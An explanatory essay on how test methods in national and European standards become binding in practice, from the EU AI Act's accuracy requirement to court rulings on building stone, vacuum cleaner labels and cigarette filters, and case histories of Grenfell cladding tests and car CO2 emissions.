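# How Measurement Definitions in National and European Standards Become De Facto AI Rules

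## What measurement standards decide and how they gain legal force

A technical standard is a published document in which experts agree how to make, test or describe something, such as a screw thread or an appliance's energy use. Most standards are voluntary, but many laws depend on them because a legal limit means little until someone specifies how to measure what it limits.

An invented example shows the effect of that choice. A law caps refrigerators at 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year. One model uses 190 kWh a year if its door is kept shut and 230 kWh if someone opens it fifty times a day. The model is legal if the door stays shut during the official test, but no shop may sell it if the test includes the fifty openings. Whoever writes the test therefore decides whether the model can be sold, even though the law's limit stays the same.

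Four terms describe what the test's author has to settle. The *metric* is the quantity a test reports, here kWh per year. Another metric, such as kWh per litre of storage, would tend to favour large refrigerators over small ones. The *system boundary* determines what the measurement counts. It includes the compressor, might or might not include a screen in the door, and probably excludes the extra electricity the kitchen's air conditioning uses to remove the refrigerator's waste heat. The *test conditions* are the circumstances fixed for the test, such as the door openings, the room temperature and how full the shelves are. The *acceptance threshold* is the value of the metric at which a product passes, here 200 kWh. The metric, system boundary and test conditions together make up the *measurement definition*. A parliament could lower the threshold from 230 to 200 kWh without affecting whether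 this model passes, if the test switched from an opened door to a shut one at the same time.

Unlike the refrigerator law, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 often gives no number. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in listed sensitive uses such as hiring, or in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (robustness is, roughly, the ability to keep working when inputs or conditions go wrong). The article leaves how to measure accuracy to later work, and directs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with measurement specialists.

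"Accuracy" could mean several things here. Suppose software screens 1,000 job applicants, of whom 50 suit the job. A program that rejects everybody is right about 950 people, so its accuracy is 95 percent, but it scores zero on another metric, the share of suitable applicants found. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the article's legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to help the people who will write the standards and benchmarks bridge the gap between the two.

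### Who writes standards

Most countries have one national standards body, which represents the country in international standards work. Britain has BSI, Germany DIN and France AFNOR, and none is a government department. The national bodies meet internationally in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, for electrical and electronic technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC publish information technology standards jointly, which is why many AI standards carry the prefix ISO/IEC.

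The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, represents the United States in ISO. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose name can suggest that it holds this role, is a federal agency that publishes influential guidance on measurement, including guidance on AI. NIST staff take part in ISO committees, but a NIST guideline does not automatically become an international standard, and companies have no general duty to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

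In Europe the central organisations are CEN and CENELEC, which work together as CEN-CENELEC and whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the AI Act standards. Their members are national standards bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*, each member must adopt every European Standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so one document becomes the national standard in 34 countries. Using the standard remains voluntary, but the withdrawal rule removes competing measurement definitions from the national catalogues. For example, a German manufacturer who preferred the old German test can no longer cite a current DIN standard that contains it.

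Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, European committees can also adopt international standards in full, including their definitions. At the end of 2024, CEN counted 16,880 European Standards, of which 6,343, or about 38 percent, were identical to ISO standards. A test method that an ISO committee agrees on can therefore enter 34 national catalogues of standards without a vote in any parliament.

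The Commission has been more selective about standards for the AI Act. It prefers international standards where they fit. But according to its guidance on AI standards, it judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

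Measurement standards gain legal force in the EU mainly through product laws. These laws typically state *essential requirements*, which describe the required results in general terms, and leave the engineering to *harmonised standards*, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. According to the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, the Act follows this approach by setting the essential requirements, while the technical details "shall be laid down in harmonised standards".

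The Commission first sends the standards organisations a request that names the legal provisions the standard should support. The organisations draft and approve a text, with an annex that maps its clauses to those provisions. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard gains legal force only when that reference is published, however many companies already use it.

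After publication, a system that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity* under Article 40 of the AI Act, which means it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the product does not conform. An authority that thinks the standard's accuracy test is poor can still challenge an AI system that passed it, but the authority has to prove that the system does not comply.

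So far the AI Act has barely used this route. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, with the others still in development. That standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers AI providers' quality management systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). There is not yet a harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or robustness under the Act. Article 40 would also allow a presumption of conformity for general-purpose AI models, but the Commission has not yet requested standards for them. It points their makers to a code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

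Legislators can also cite a standard directly, by writing its title or number into the rule. Many American states and cities do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. Direct citation is stronger than a presumption because the cited method becomes part of the rule, and a company may not substitute a better test unless the rule allows alternatives. Citing a dated edition fixes the measurement definition until the legislator amends the rule, while citing the latest edition lets the standards committee change the law by revising its own document. Some legal systems restrict references to the latest edition for that reason.

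Some states make national standards mandatory in themselves. China has both mandatory national standards, labelled GB, and recommended ones, labelled GB/T. Companies may not make, import or sell products that fail a mandatory standard. A recommended standard can still bind companies if a regulation cites it or a regulator uses it to judge applications.

The remaining routes need no legislation. A buyer can write a standard into a purchase contract, so that a supplier who fails the test is in breach. Public authorities can require certification in tenders and reject bidders who lack it. An insurer can refuse cover, or charge more, for a building or product that does not meet a named standard. These requirements bind only those who want the contract or the cover, but the buyers who impose them may make up most of the market for a company that sells mainly to hospitals or governments.

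### What it costs to decline the standard

A company may legally ignore the harmonised standards and prove compliance with the AI Act in its own way. The steps it must then take depend on the type of system.

Under Annex IV, every provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation that lists the metrics it used and explains why they suit the system. The provider must also list any harmonised standards it applied. If it applied none, it must provide "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet each requirement and list any other standards and specifications it relied on.

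The larger difference can be who checks the result. For some systems, the provider does the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. For others, a *notified body* takes part. This is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Article 43 sets the rules for the listed sensitive uses. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

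| High-risk system | Provider applies the harmonised standards in full | Provider declines them or applies only part |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | Chooses between internal control and a notified body | Must use a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or education | Internal control | Internal control |
| AI in products under listed EU safety laws, such as toys | May assess itself where the product law offers that in return for applying standards | Loses that option |

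Makers of biometric systems and many regulated products can avoid an outside assessment, with its fees and waiting time, by applying the standard. A biometrics company must go to a notified body if it declines the standard or if the Commission has not yet cited one for it to apply. Under the Act, a hiring software company can reject the standard and still assess itself, but it must then argue that its own approach complies and accept more risk.

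Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe a company without a standard as having to defend its own approach "line by line", while a company with one can point to a shared method whose adequacy others have already examined. Without a standard, assessors also receive evidence in a different form from every applicant. According to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025), well-designed standards spare companies from developing custom solutions that require heavy research and development. A large AI company may be able to afford a measurement laboratory and a legal team to defend its methods, but a firm of twenty people probably can't, so the voluntary standard may be its only practical option.

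In 2026, EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules after the standards ran late, even though the Act did not make companies' duties conditional on finished standards. The new dates are December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the recitals of the amending regulation, legislators attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, so the postponement cannot be attributed to the standards alone. Still, it suggests that legislators saw little prospect of most companies complying without finished standards.

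If the standards organisations fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself, under certain conditions, and these carry the same presumption. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". The natural reading is that even a company that thinks the official specification measures the wrong thing will be judged against it.

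### The claim in four links

The claim that a standard's measurement definition becomes the rule in practice is really a chain of four claims, and each can fail separately.

1. **The law leaves the quantity open.** Article 15's "appropriate" accuracy is an example. Where a law fixes its own metric and test, the legislator has made the decision and the claim does not apply.
2. **A standard defines the quantity.** A standard can also avoid doing so, by prescribing procedures and records and leaving the metric to the company. It may define a metric and leave out the threshold. Bisconti and Galisai think that general AI standards have to do this, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave thresholds to further standards for each sector.
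3. **Authorities, courts and buyers treat passing the test as obeying the law.** The presumption of conformity pushes them in that direction, but it is rebuttable, and how often anyone rebuts it is a matter of practice.
4. **The definition is costly to change later.** Laboratories buy equipment for a test, companies design products around it, and old results stop being comparable when it changes. Economists have models of this condition, called *lock-in*, in which a definition stays in use because replacing it costs too much, even when people know a better one. If change turns out to be cheap, a poor definition may still govern for a while, but someone can correct it.

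The texts of laws and standards show whether a law leaves a quantity undefined and whether a standard defines it. Energy measurements and experiments on safety tests show how much the result depends on the definition chosen. Court rulings and enforcement records help show whether passing a standard's test counts as complying with the law. Histories of older product tests, together with economic theory, help show what it costs to change a definition later.

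## Court rulings on test methods

Two EU courts in Luxembourg have been asked whether passing a standard's test counts as obeying the law, in disputes about building stone, vacuum cleaners, cigarettes, and toys and jewellery. The General Court hears companies' challenges to the European Commission's acts. The Court of Justice hears appeals against the General Court's rulings and answers questions about EU law from national courts, which then decide the dispute.

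### Cracked floors in Dublin

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on a 225 mm layer of crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks then appeared in the floors and ceilings and made the building unusable. The builder repaired it for €1.5 million and sued the supplier in 2008. The Irish High Court found that the stone contained pyrite, a mineral of iron and sulphur that can expand when it reacts with air and moisture. It also found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard for such material.

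The dispute concerned the stone's total sulphur content. EN 13242 sets categories for the maximum content and refers laboratories to a chemical test in another standard, EN 1744-1. The builder's evidence came from stone it had removed from the finished building. Ireland's Supreme Court therefore asked whether a buyer could prove a breach only by using the prescribed test at the time the supplier produced or delivered the stone.

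In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret EN 13242, even though a private organisation had written it, because a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". A product that meets the standard gains the presumption of conformity and can therefore circulate throughout the EU. Member states may not add their own requirements, and the judges recalled that they had ruled against Germany in 2014 for doing so with construction products. A national authority that finds a harmonised test too lenient therefore can't simply require a stricter one before the product goes on sale.

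The standard had much less force in the builder's own dispute. The judges reasoned that the construction products directive regulated access to the market and did not affect national rules of evidence in contract disputes. The Irish court could accept other tests, made at other times, and did not have to presume that stone meeting the standard was fit for its purpose. A supplier whose stone meets the standard can therefore sell it legally in every member state and still owe a customer damages.

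The Court treated the standard as EU law partly because the Commission supervised it. The Commission had given CEN detailed instructions, including that a standard should generally name only one test method for each property. But CEN had adopted EN 1744-1, the document that contains the sulphur test, without a Commission mandate. The Commission therefore had firmer control over the choice of properties than over how laboratories measure them.

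Before the *James Elliott Construction* ruling, people took it as self-evident that technical standards were voluntary and lay outside EU law, according to van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin's *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (2017). The European Parliament responded to the ruling in July 2017 with a resolution asking for more control over standards and more accountability for them.

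### Vacuum cleaners tested empty

A 2010 EU directive provided for labels that tell shoppers how much energy appliances consume "during use", and the Commission adopted the regulation for vacuum cleaners in May 2013. Its test, as the Court of Justice later described it in *Dyson Ltd and Others v European Commission* (2024), began with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, challenged this condition. It argued that testing with an empty receptacle made competitors' cleaners look better, because a cleaner with a bag loses performance as the bag fills.

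The General Court rejected Dyson's challenge in 2015. It doubted that a test with a loaded receptacle was reproducible, that is, that different laboratories would get the same result. It said laboratories would have to test the same sample in turn to establish this, and nobody had done so. Dyson appealed.

The *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017* revisited the Commission's powers. The EU's legislature may leave details of a law to the Commission, but it must make the essential political choices itself, and the Commission may not depart from them. The Court of Justice held that informing consumers about products' energy efficiency during use was such a choice, because the directive's purpose was to steer shoppers towards products that consume less energy in use.

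The Court then had to interpret "during use". The Commission argued that the phrase was meant to exclude the energy used to make, distribute and dispose of the machine. On that reading, it would determine which stages of the machine's life count but leave the test conditions open. The Court accepted that the phrase might also exclude that energy, but held that actual conditions of use were its "very meaning". The Commission therefore had to choose a method as close as possible to real use, with the receptacle filled to a certain level, while taking into account the scientific validity of the results and the accuracy of the information.

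The remaining question was whether the loaded test was reproducible. This test, which Dyson favoured, came from a standard of CENELEC, the same European organisation whose studies the Commission cited in defence of the empty test. Dyson had also submitted a report from an accredited laboratory. The Court of Justice found that the General Court had wrongly described Dyson's position as resting on one laboratory's test and had not explained why it dismissed the other evidence. It sent the case back for the General Court to examine the question properly.

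In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court read the appeal judgment as requiring a test to use a filled receptacle and to produce scientifically valid results. The Commission had tested empty machines, so it failed the first condition and the court did not rule on the second. Because all the information on the label depended on the empty test, the court annulled the entire regulation. It added that if no loaded test was good enough, the Commission could have asked the legislature to amend the directive. This is a severe rule for regulators, who may have to choose between a realistic test that laboratories can't yet repeat reliably and a repeatable one that is unrealistic.

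| Date | Event | Time since the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2013 | Commission adopts the regulation | |
| 1 September 2014 | Labels become compulsory | 1 year 4 months |
| 11 November 2015 | General Court rejects Dyson's challenge | 2 years 6 months |
| 11 May 2017 | Court of Justice overturns that judgment | 4 years |
| 8 November 2018 | General Court annuls the regulation | 5 years 6 months |
| 19 January 2019 | Annulment takes effect | 5 years 8 months |
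| 11 January 2024 | Court of Justice rejects Dyson's damages claim | 10 years 8 months |

Vacuum cleaners thus carried labels based on an unlawful test for more than four years. Dyson's victory did not replace that test with a better one. In *Vacuum cleaners energy labelling annulled effective immediately*, ProductIP (2019) told manufacturers that no energy label for vacuum cleaners was possible until a new regulation came into force.

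Dyson then sued for damages. Its main claim was for €176.1 million, the loss it calculated compared with having no label. In the alternative, it claimed €127.1 million, its loss compared with having a label based on a loaded test. The second sum, which appears in the General Court's *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021), is Dyson's own estimate of what a single test condition cost it, and Dyson had an incentive to estimate high.

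The General Court rejected Dyson's claim. It agreed that the Commission had no discretion to ignore an essential element of the directive, but EU institutions pay compensation only for a "sufficiently serious" breach. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the 2021 judgment, the judges found that there had been "legitimate doubts" in 2013 about whether the loaded test gave valid and accurate results. Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the Court of Justice), disagreed and proposed in 2023 that the Court find the breach serious enough. The Court did not follow her. Its final ruling, which it summarised in *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024), accepted that the difficulty of interpreting the directive and the technical complexity could excuse the Commission's error. Dyson therefore received no compensation for its losses,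 even though the scientific doubts had not been enough to save the Commission's test.

### Cigarettes with open filter holes

A 2014 EU directive limits the emissions from each cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and names the ISO standards laboratories must use to measure them. A machine smokes the cigarette and collects the emissions. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The ISO method leaves these holes open, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of them.

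The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, repeated the measurements in 2018 with the holes covered. According to *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (TabakNee, 2026), emissions in actual use are on average two to three times the ISO result. TabakNee belongs to the Youth Smoking Prevention foundation, the campaign group that brought the case. TabakNee also notes that the number and size of puffs in RIVM's tests were closer to real smoking, so the holes probably don't explain the whole difference.

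DutchNews.nl (2022) reported a much larger figure, with tar at up to 26 times "the official norm". If that meant the legal limit, one cigarette would yield 260 mg, which is implausible. The figure is more likely the ratio between the two readings for a single brand, since a heavily ventilated cigarette can have a very low ISO reading.

In 2018 the foundation asked the Dutch product safety authority, NVWA, to enforce the limits against cigarettes that exceeded them in realistic tests. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. According to the EU court's press release *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the judges held that the ISO method was valid and bound manufacturers, but did not bind the general public, including the foundation, because the EU had never published it in the Official Journal.

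Oddly, a manufacturer could rely on one test while its critics relied on another. In November 2022, the Rotterdam court found that the ISO method did not fit the directive, because it took too little account of how smokers obstruct the filter when they use a cigarette as intended. DutchNews.nl reported in *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) that the judges saw "strong indications" that filter cigarettes on sale might break the limits, and gave the NVWA six weeks to start ensuring compliance.

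On appeal, a higher Dutch tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether it mattered that the foundation had been able to read the standards. The Court ruled in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) that it did, and that people who have had access to the official text cannot demand measurements by another method just because the EU did not publish the standards in the Official Journal. The foundation had consulted the standards for its lawsuit, so the ISO test bound it as well. The case went back to the Dutch tribunal for a final judgment, and TabakNee thinks a very different outcome is unlikely.

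TabakNee reports that even the NVWA and the Dutch health ministry agree in principle that the method is inadequate. But they cannot replace it on their own. The National Committee Against Smoking points out in *Cigarette emissions* (2026), a critical commentary on the ruling, that the EU's institutions, particularly the Commission, have the power to adapt the method.

Both the vacuum cleaner test and the cigarette test depart from real use, but the courts struck down only the first, mostly because of where lawmakers put each test. The Commission had put the vacuum cleaner test, which used an empty receptacle, in a subordinate regulation that had to respect the words "during use" in the directive above it. For cigarettes, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had written the ISO method into the directive itself. A challenger could argue that the method conflicted with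 the directive's reference to intended use, but the same legislature had adopted both.

A harmonised standard under the AI Act would rank below the Act, which makes it more like the test in the vacuum cleaner case. Someone could argue that an accuracy test unrelated to how people use a system doesn't meet Article 15. The precedent isn't exact, because Dyson successfully challenged a test in a Commission regulation, and no court annulled a harmonised standard in that case or the other three.

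### Who may read the standards

Standards bodies sell their documents, and copyright protects them. This becomes awkward when a document contains a compulsory test method, as CEN's standards on nickel do. Nickel causes skin allergies, so REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, limits how much of it jewellery and other items in long contact with skin may release. The limit for most of these items is 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week. Under EN 1811, laboratories leave the item in artificial sweat for a week and then measure the dissolved nickel. If the item has a coating, they first simulate wear and corrosion under EN 12472. REACH requires these methods, so a jeweller cannot prove compliance by using a different liquid or a shorter soak.

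Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of EN 12472 and three toy safety standards. The Commission refused, and the General Court upheld its decision in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal in March 2024. Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the Court had found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure and that the ruling threatened a lucrative business for the standards bodies. The Court built on *James Elliott*, reasoning that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, citizens need to be able to see what the law requires of a product. The argument was even stronger for the nickel standard, EN 12472, because REACH had made its method mandatory.

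The ruling left the question of ownership open. The Advocate General had proposed that harmonised standards have no copyright protection. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), CEN and CENELEC welcomed that the judges had not adopted this proposal.

The dispute then spread to international standards. In September 2024 the Commission decided to grant requests for access to standards belonging to ISO and IEC, and in December the two organisations sued. According to the Official Journal's French notice of the case, *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025), they want the General Court to annul that decision. In the English notice, *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, they argue that the Commission should have consulted them, that it never assessed whether the public interest in reading harmonised standards extends to international ones, and that it failed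 to consider possible harm to international relations. The case appears to be undecided. It matters because many European standards are copies of ISO documents.

The cigarette ruling of April 2026 strengthened the case for access. Under the ruling, when an EU law that protects an interest such as health imposes obligations through international standards, individuals must be able to consult the official text free of charge. The Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must bear the cost, in particular where intellectual property rights protect the standards. In *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, a report for the news service MLex, Clarke-Williams (2026) concluded that ISO might have to provide free access to many of its documents. CEN and CENELEC (2026) again stressed that the Court had not changed copyright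 protection.

Practice has changed more slowly. According to ILP Lab's *Report on opening technical standards and copyright*, the Dutch national standards body's portal gives limited free access to only some harmonised standards.

Free access to standards lets outsiders find and criticise a questionable test condition, such as an open filter hole. But the foundation's defeat shows that free access can also give the official test more legal force. The foundation could use its own method only while the official one did not bind it, and once the EU makes the standards freely available, hardly anyone will be able to claim that exemption.

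### The case that standards remain voluntary

Many lawyers dispute that harmonised standards have become law. According to the *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards*, the words "part of Union law" in *James Elliott* concern only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. The judgment gives this reading good support. The Court noted that it may interpret non-binding EU measures, so its power to interpret a standard does not make the standard compulsory. It quoted the construction products directive, under which standards "must remain non-mandatory texts", and accepted that a manufacturer may prove compliance by other means. It also held that the Irish court was not bound by the standard's own test method.

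The other disputes also fit this view. Jewellers must use the nickel test because REACH requires it, and cigarette makers must use the ISO method because a directive requires it. The vacuum cleaner test was part of a Commission regulation. In each case a public institution's act created the duty, and the standard alone would have bound nobody. A defender can add that legislators remain free to withdraw the reference if they dislike the test.

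This account seems right about manufacturers' legal obligations but is weaker on the position of public authorities. Under *James Elliott*, a member state may not add requirements for products that meet the harmonised standard, so a standard that is optional for manufacturers still limits what the state can require of them.

The alternatives may also be of little practical use. In the 2024 judgment on toys and nickel, the Court of Justice accepted that companies may find it difficult or even impossible to prove compliance in another way, such as with an individual expert report, because of administrative difficulties and extra cost. It relied on *Fra.bo*, a 2012 case about an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings that had lost its certificate from a private German body. The company could in principle still sell in Germany, but almost all German customers bought certified fittings. Kanevskaia's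 *Is it really all about the money?* examines what the 2024 ruling means for the future of European standardisation.

Judgments can't show how common such situations are. They establish what force a standard has when somebody contests it, and the Dyson litigation proves that a court can strike down an official test, but the parties who reach court are unusual. Dyson could afford more than ten years of litigation, and the Dutch foundation exists to fight the tobacco industry. Law reports don't cover companies that follow a standard because their customers expect it, or inspectors who simply accept a test certificate.

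Even the authorities in these cases differed. The Dutch regulator refused to consider anything but the ISO readings, while the Irish courts relied on tests of stone from the damaged building. Finding out which approach is typical would require inspection records showing how often authorities question a product that has passed the standard's test, and how often companies try to prove compliance without that test.

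## Case histories: fire tests, car emissions and crash dummies

Some official product tests have existed long enough for researchers to compare their results with real fires, fuel use and injuries. These comparisons show how much test results can differ from what happens in practice, and how long a measurement definition can remain in effect after people learn that it is misleading.

A product can do better in its test than in use for three reasons. An *unrepresentative test* leaves out something that matters in use, so the result is misleading even if the maker is honest and ignores the test when designing the product. *Optimisation to the test* means using settings or designs that the rules allow to improve the result, with little benefit to users. *Cheating* means breaking the test's rules or deceiving the people who rely on it, for example by hiding part of what the laboratory tested.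 A better measurement definition fixes an unrepresentative test and can limit optimisation, but it does little to stop cheating. Inspections and independent checks are needed to catch that.

### Cladding and Class 0

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, burned on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in panels made of two thin aluminium sheets with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The public inquiry's first report, in 2019, found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast.

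The law in England required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, given the building's height, use and position, but it named no test. For buildings taller than 18 metres, government guidance called Approved Document B recommended that the outer surface of the wall have either a British rating called Class 0 or a European rating called Class B. Builders could depart from the guidance if they complied with the law in another way.

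A panel could earn Class 0 by passing two tests from the British Standard BS 476. In part 7, a laboratory sets a strip about 90 cm long at right angles to a radiant heater and records how far flames travel along its surface in ten minutes. In part 6, it places a piece 22.5 cm square in a small chamber, heats its face for twenty minutes and measures how much heat the material adds. These tests suited linings on indoor walls and ceilings better than the outside of a tower.

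Both tests heat the face of the sample, where the aluminium protects the plastic. On a building, fire can also reach the plastic through cut edges and joints, or from the air gap behind the panels. The tests leave out the joints, the gap, the insulation behind it, the windows and the height over which a fire can grow. An honest manufacturer could therefore get a Class 0 rating for a panel that burned fiercely once it was part of a wall.

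A third test, BS 8414, is much closer to a real fire. The laboratory builds a complete wall system, including insulation and cladding, on a rig at least eight metres high with a main wall and a side wing. A large wood fire at the bottom sends flames out of an opening, much as a burning room does after its window breaks. A separate guide, BR 135, sets the acceptance threshold, not BS 8414 itself. The system fails if, within the first 15 minutes, sensors five metres above the opening get more than 600 °C hotter than at the start for at least 30 seconds.

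Even this test omits ordinary windows and ventilation outlets, and the people who build the rig are likely to be more careful than a contractor in a hurry. The result also holds only for the exact combination of materials on the rig, so it does not cover a wall with the same insulation behind a different panel.

In June 1999, fire spread up the outside of Garnock Court, a tower block in Irvine, Scotland, and killed a resident. A House of Commons committee then recommended that cladding on tall buildings be either entirely non-combustible or proven in a large-scale test. The government later added the large-scale test to its guidance, but only as an alternative to Class 0. In 2001, researchers working for the government ran a large-scale test on a wall with aluminium and polyethylene panels, and it burned violently even though the panels were rated Class 0. According to the Grenfell Tower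 Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, the responsible department did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. The inquiry concluded that Class 0 was an unsuitable way to judge external wall panels and that the department knew of the danger well before the Grenfell fire.

The inquiry also found serious dishonesty among manufacturers. Arconic made the Grenfell panels, which were folded into box-like "cassettes". It had French test results from 2004 showing that cassettes did far worse than flat riveted panels. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this danger from the market from 2005 onwards.

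Celotex made most of the tower's insulation. Its first BS 8414 test failed in early 2014. For the second test, the company added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points on the rig. The system passed, but the test report did not mention the boards. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the formerly public laboratory that ran the test, was complicit.

A third company, Kingspan, began with something closer to optimisation. In 2005, its insulation passed the BS 8414 fire test behind cement-based boards that do not burn, which the rules allowed. Kingspan then claimed that the pass made the insulation suitable for tall buildings, whatever the rest of the wall contained. It kept relying on the 2005 result after it changed the product and later tests went badly. The inquiry found that Kingspan knew its claim was false.

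The Grenfell fire involved both an unrepresentative test and cheating. A better test alone would not have prevented the cheating, since Celotex deceived its customers using the large-scale test, the more realistic of the two methods.

The Grenfell Tower inquiry's first report found that the tower's walls did not comply with the Building Regulations, because they promoted the spread of fire instead of resisting it. Meeting Class 0 had therefore never been enough to satisfy the law, but much of the industry had treated it as enough for years, and nobody in authority corrected them before the fire. The final report recommended that the guidance clearly warn readers that following it does not guarantee compliance with the law.

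In December 2018, the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres, with some exceptions. For these buildings, the ban mattered more than the later removal of the British tests. Arconic's riveted panel had once achieved the European Class B, so switching from the British test to the European one alone might have allowed the panel. The ban kept the European system but raised the threshold to Class A2, which polyethylene-cored panels cannot reach.

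Class 0 stayed in the guidance after the ban. *New updates to Approved Document B (Fire Safety)* (2024), a government letter to building control bodies, announced that references to BS 476 tests of how materials react to fire would be removed from the guidance on 2 March 2025, with transitional arrangements for projects already under way. References to the BS 476 tests of how long a door or wall holds back a fire remain until September 2029. The ban came 19 years after the committee's 1999 recommendation, and the removal of Class 0 came after 25.

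### Car fuel use and carbon dioxide

EU law limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each carmaker's new cars. The first binding limits, adopted in 2009, relied on an existing laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* dates the NEDC to 1992 and describes it as a 20-minute, six-mile drive with gentle acceleration and low average speeds.

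The rules left carmakers many legal ways to improve their results. They could begin with a fully charged battery and let it run down, so the engine did not have to recharge it. They could test a car without heavy optional equipment. The laboratory could be as warm as 30 °C, which helps a cold engine, and the car's air conditioning stayed off. To set the resistance of the rollers, carmakers first let the car coast to a stop on a track, for which they could choose favourable tyres and a smooth surface. They could also declare a CO2 value up to 4 percent below the one they had measured.

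The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, has compared official CO2 values with fuel records that drivers enter on a German website, Spritmonitor.de. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that real emissions exceeded official ones by 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 percent for those registered in 2016.

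The size of the gap depends on whose fuel records researchers use. In an older ICCT series, which combined data on more than a million cars in eight countries, the gap rose from 9 percent in 2001 to a peak of 42 percent. Auto Express reported that the 42 percent was an average of 39 percent for private cars and 45 percent for company cars. Both series show the same steep rise.

The growth of the gap is better evidence of its cause than its size is. The NEDC hardly changed in those years, so if the driving pattern had been the only problem, the gap should have stayed roughly constant. Some of the increase may come from technologies such as automatic engine shut-off, which saves more fuel in a test with long stops, or from wider use of air conditioning. But the gap should also grow if carmakers learned to use the permitted settings more fully. It was 4 percent in 2001, which shows that the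 same test could come close to real use before they did.

The binding limits cannot explain the whole rise. According to ICCT (2024), cars built in 2009 had official emissions of 146 grams per kilometre (g/km) and real emissions of 172, already a gap of 18 percent. By 2022, official emissions had fallen by 19.5 percent on the old test's scale, but real emissions by only 5.8 percent.

The replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. The ICCT had been reporting on the gap since 2012. The new test lasts 30 minutes and covers 14 miles, with higher speeds and harder acceleration than the old test. It also accounts for optional equipment and energy drawn from the battery.

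The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the new test, the WLTP, in 2014, before the "Dieselgate" scandal that Autocar presents as the reason for it. The scandal broke in September 2015, when US authorities announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and turned on full pollution controls only then. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. The cheating concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The CO2 gap had been growing for more than a decade, and carmakers could produce much of it without breaking any rule.

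CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2016) quotes Peter Mock, the ICCT's European director, predicting that the new test, the WLTP, would halve the gap but that "new loopholes" could let it grow again. He was about right, as the ICCT's earlier studies of drivers' records found a gap of roughly 8 percent for cars registered in 2018 and 14 percent for those registered in 2022.

According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, disputed the second figure, saying the drivers' records were "not fully representative". ACEA said that the EU's only official source was the on-board fuel meter, required in new cars since 2021, and that the meters had not yet produced enough data to establish a trend.

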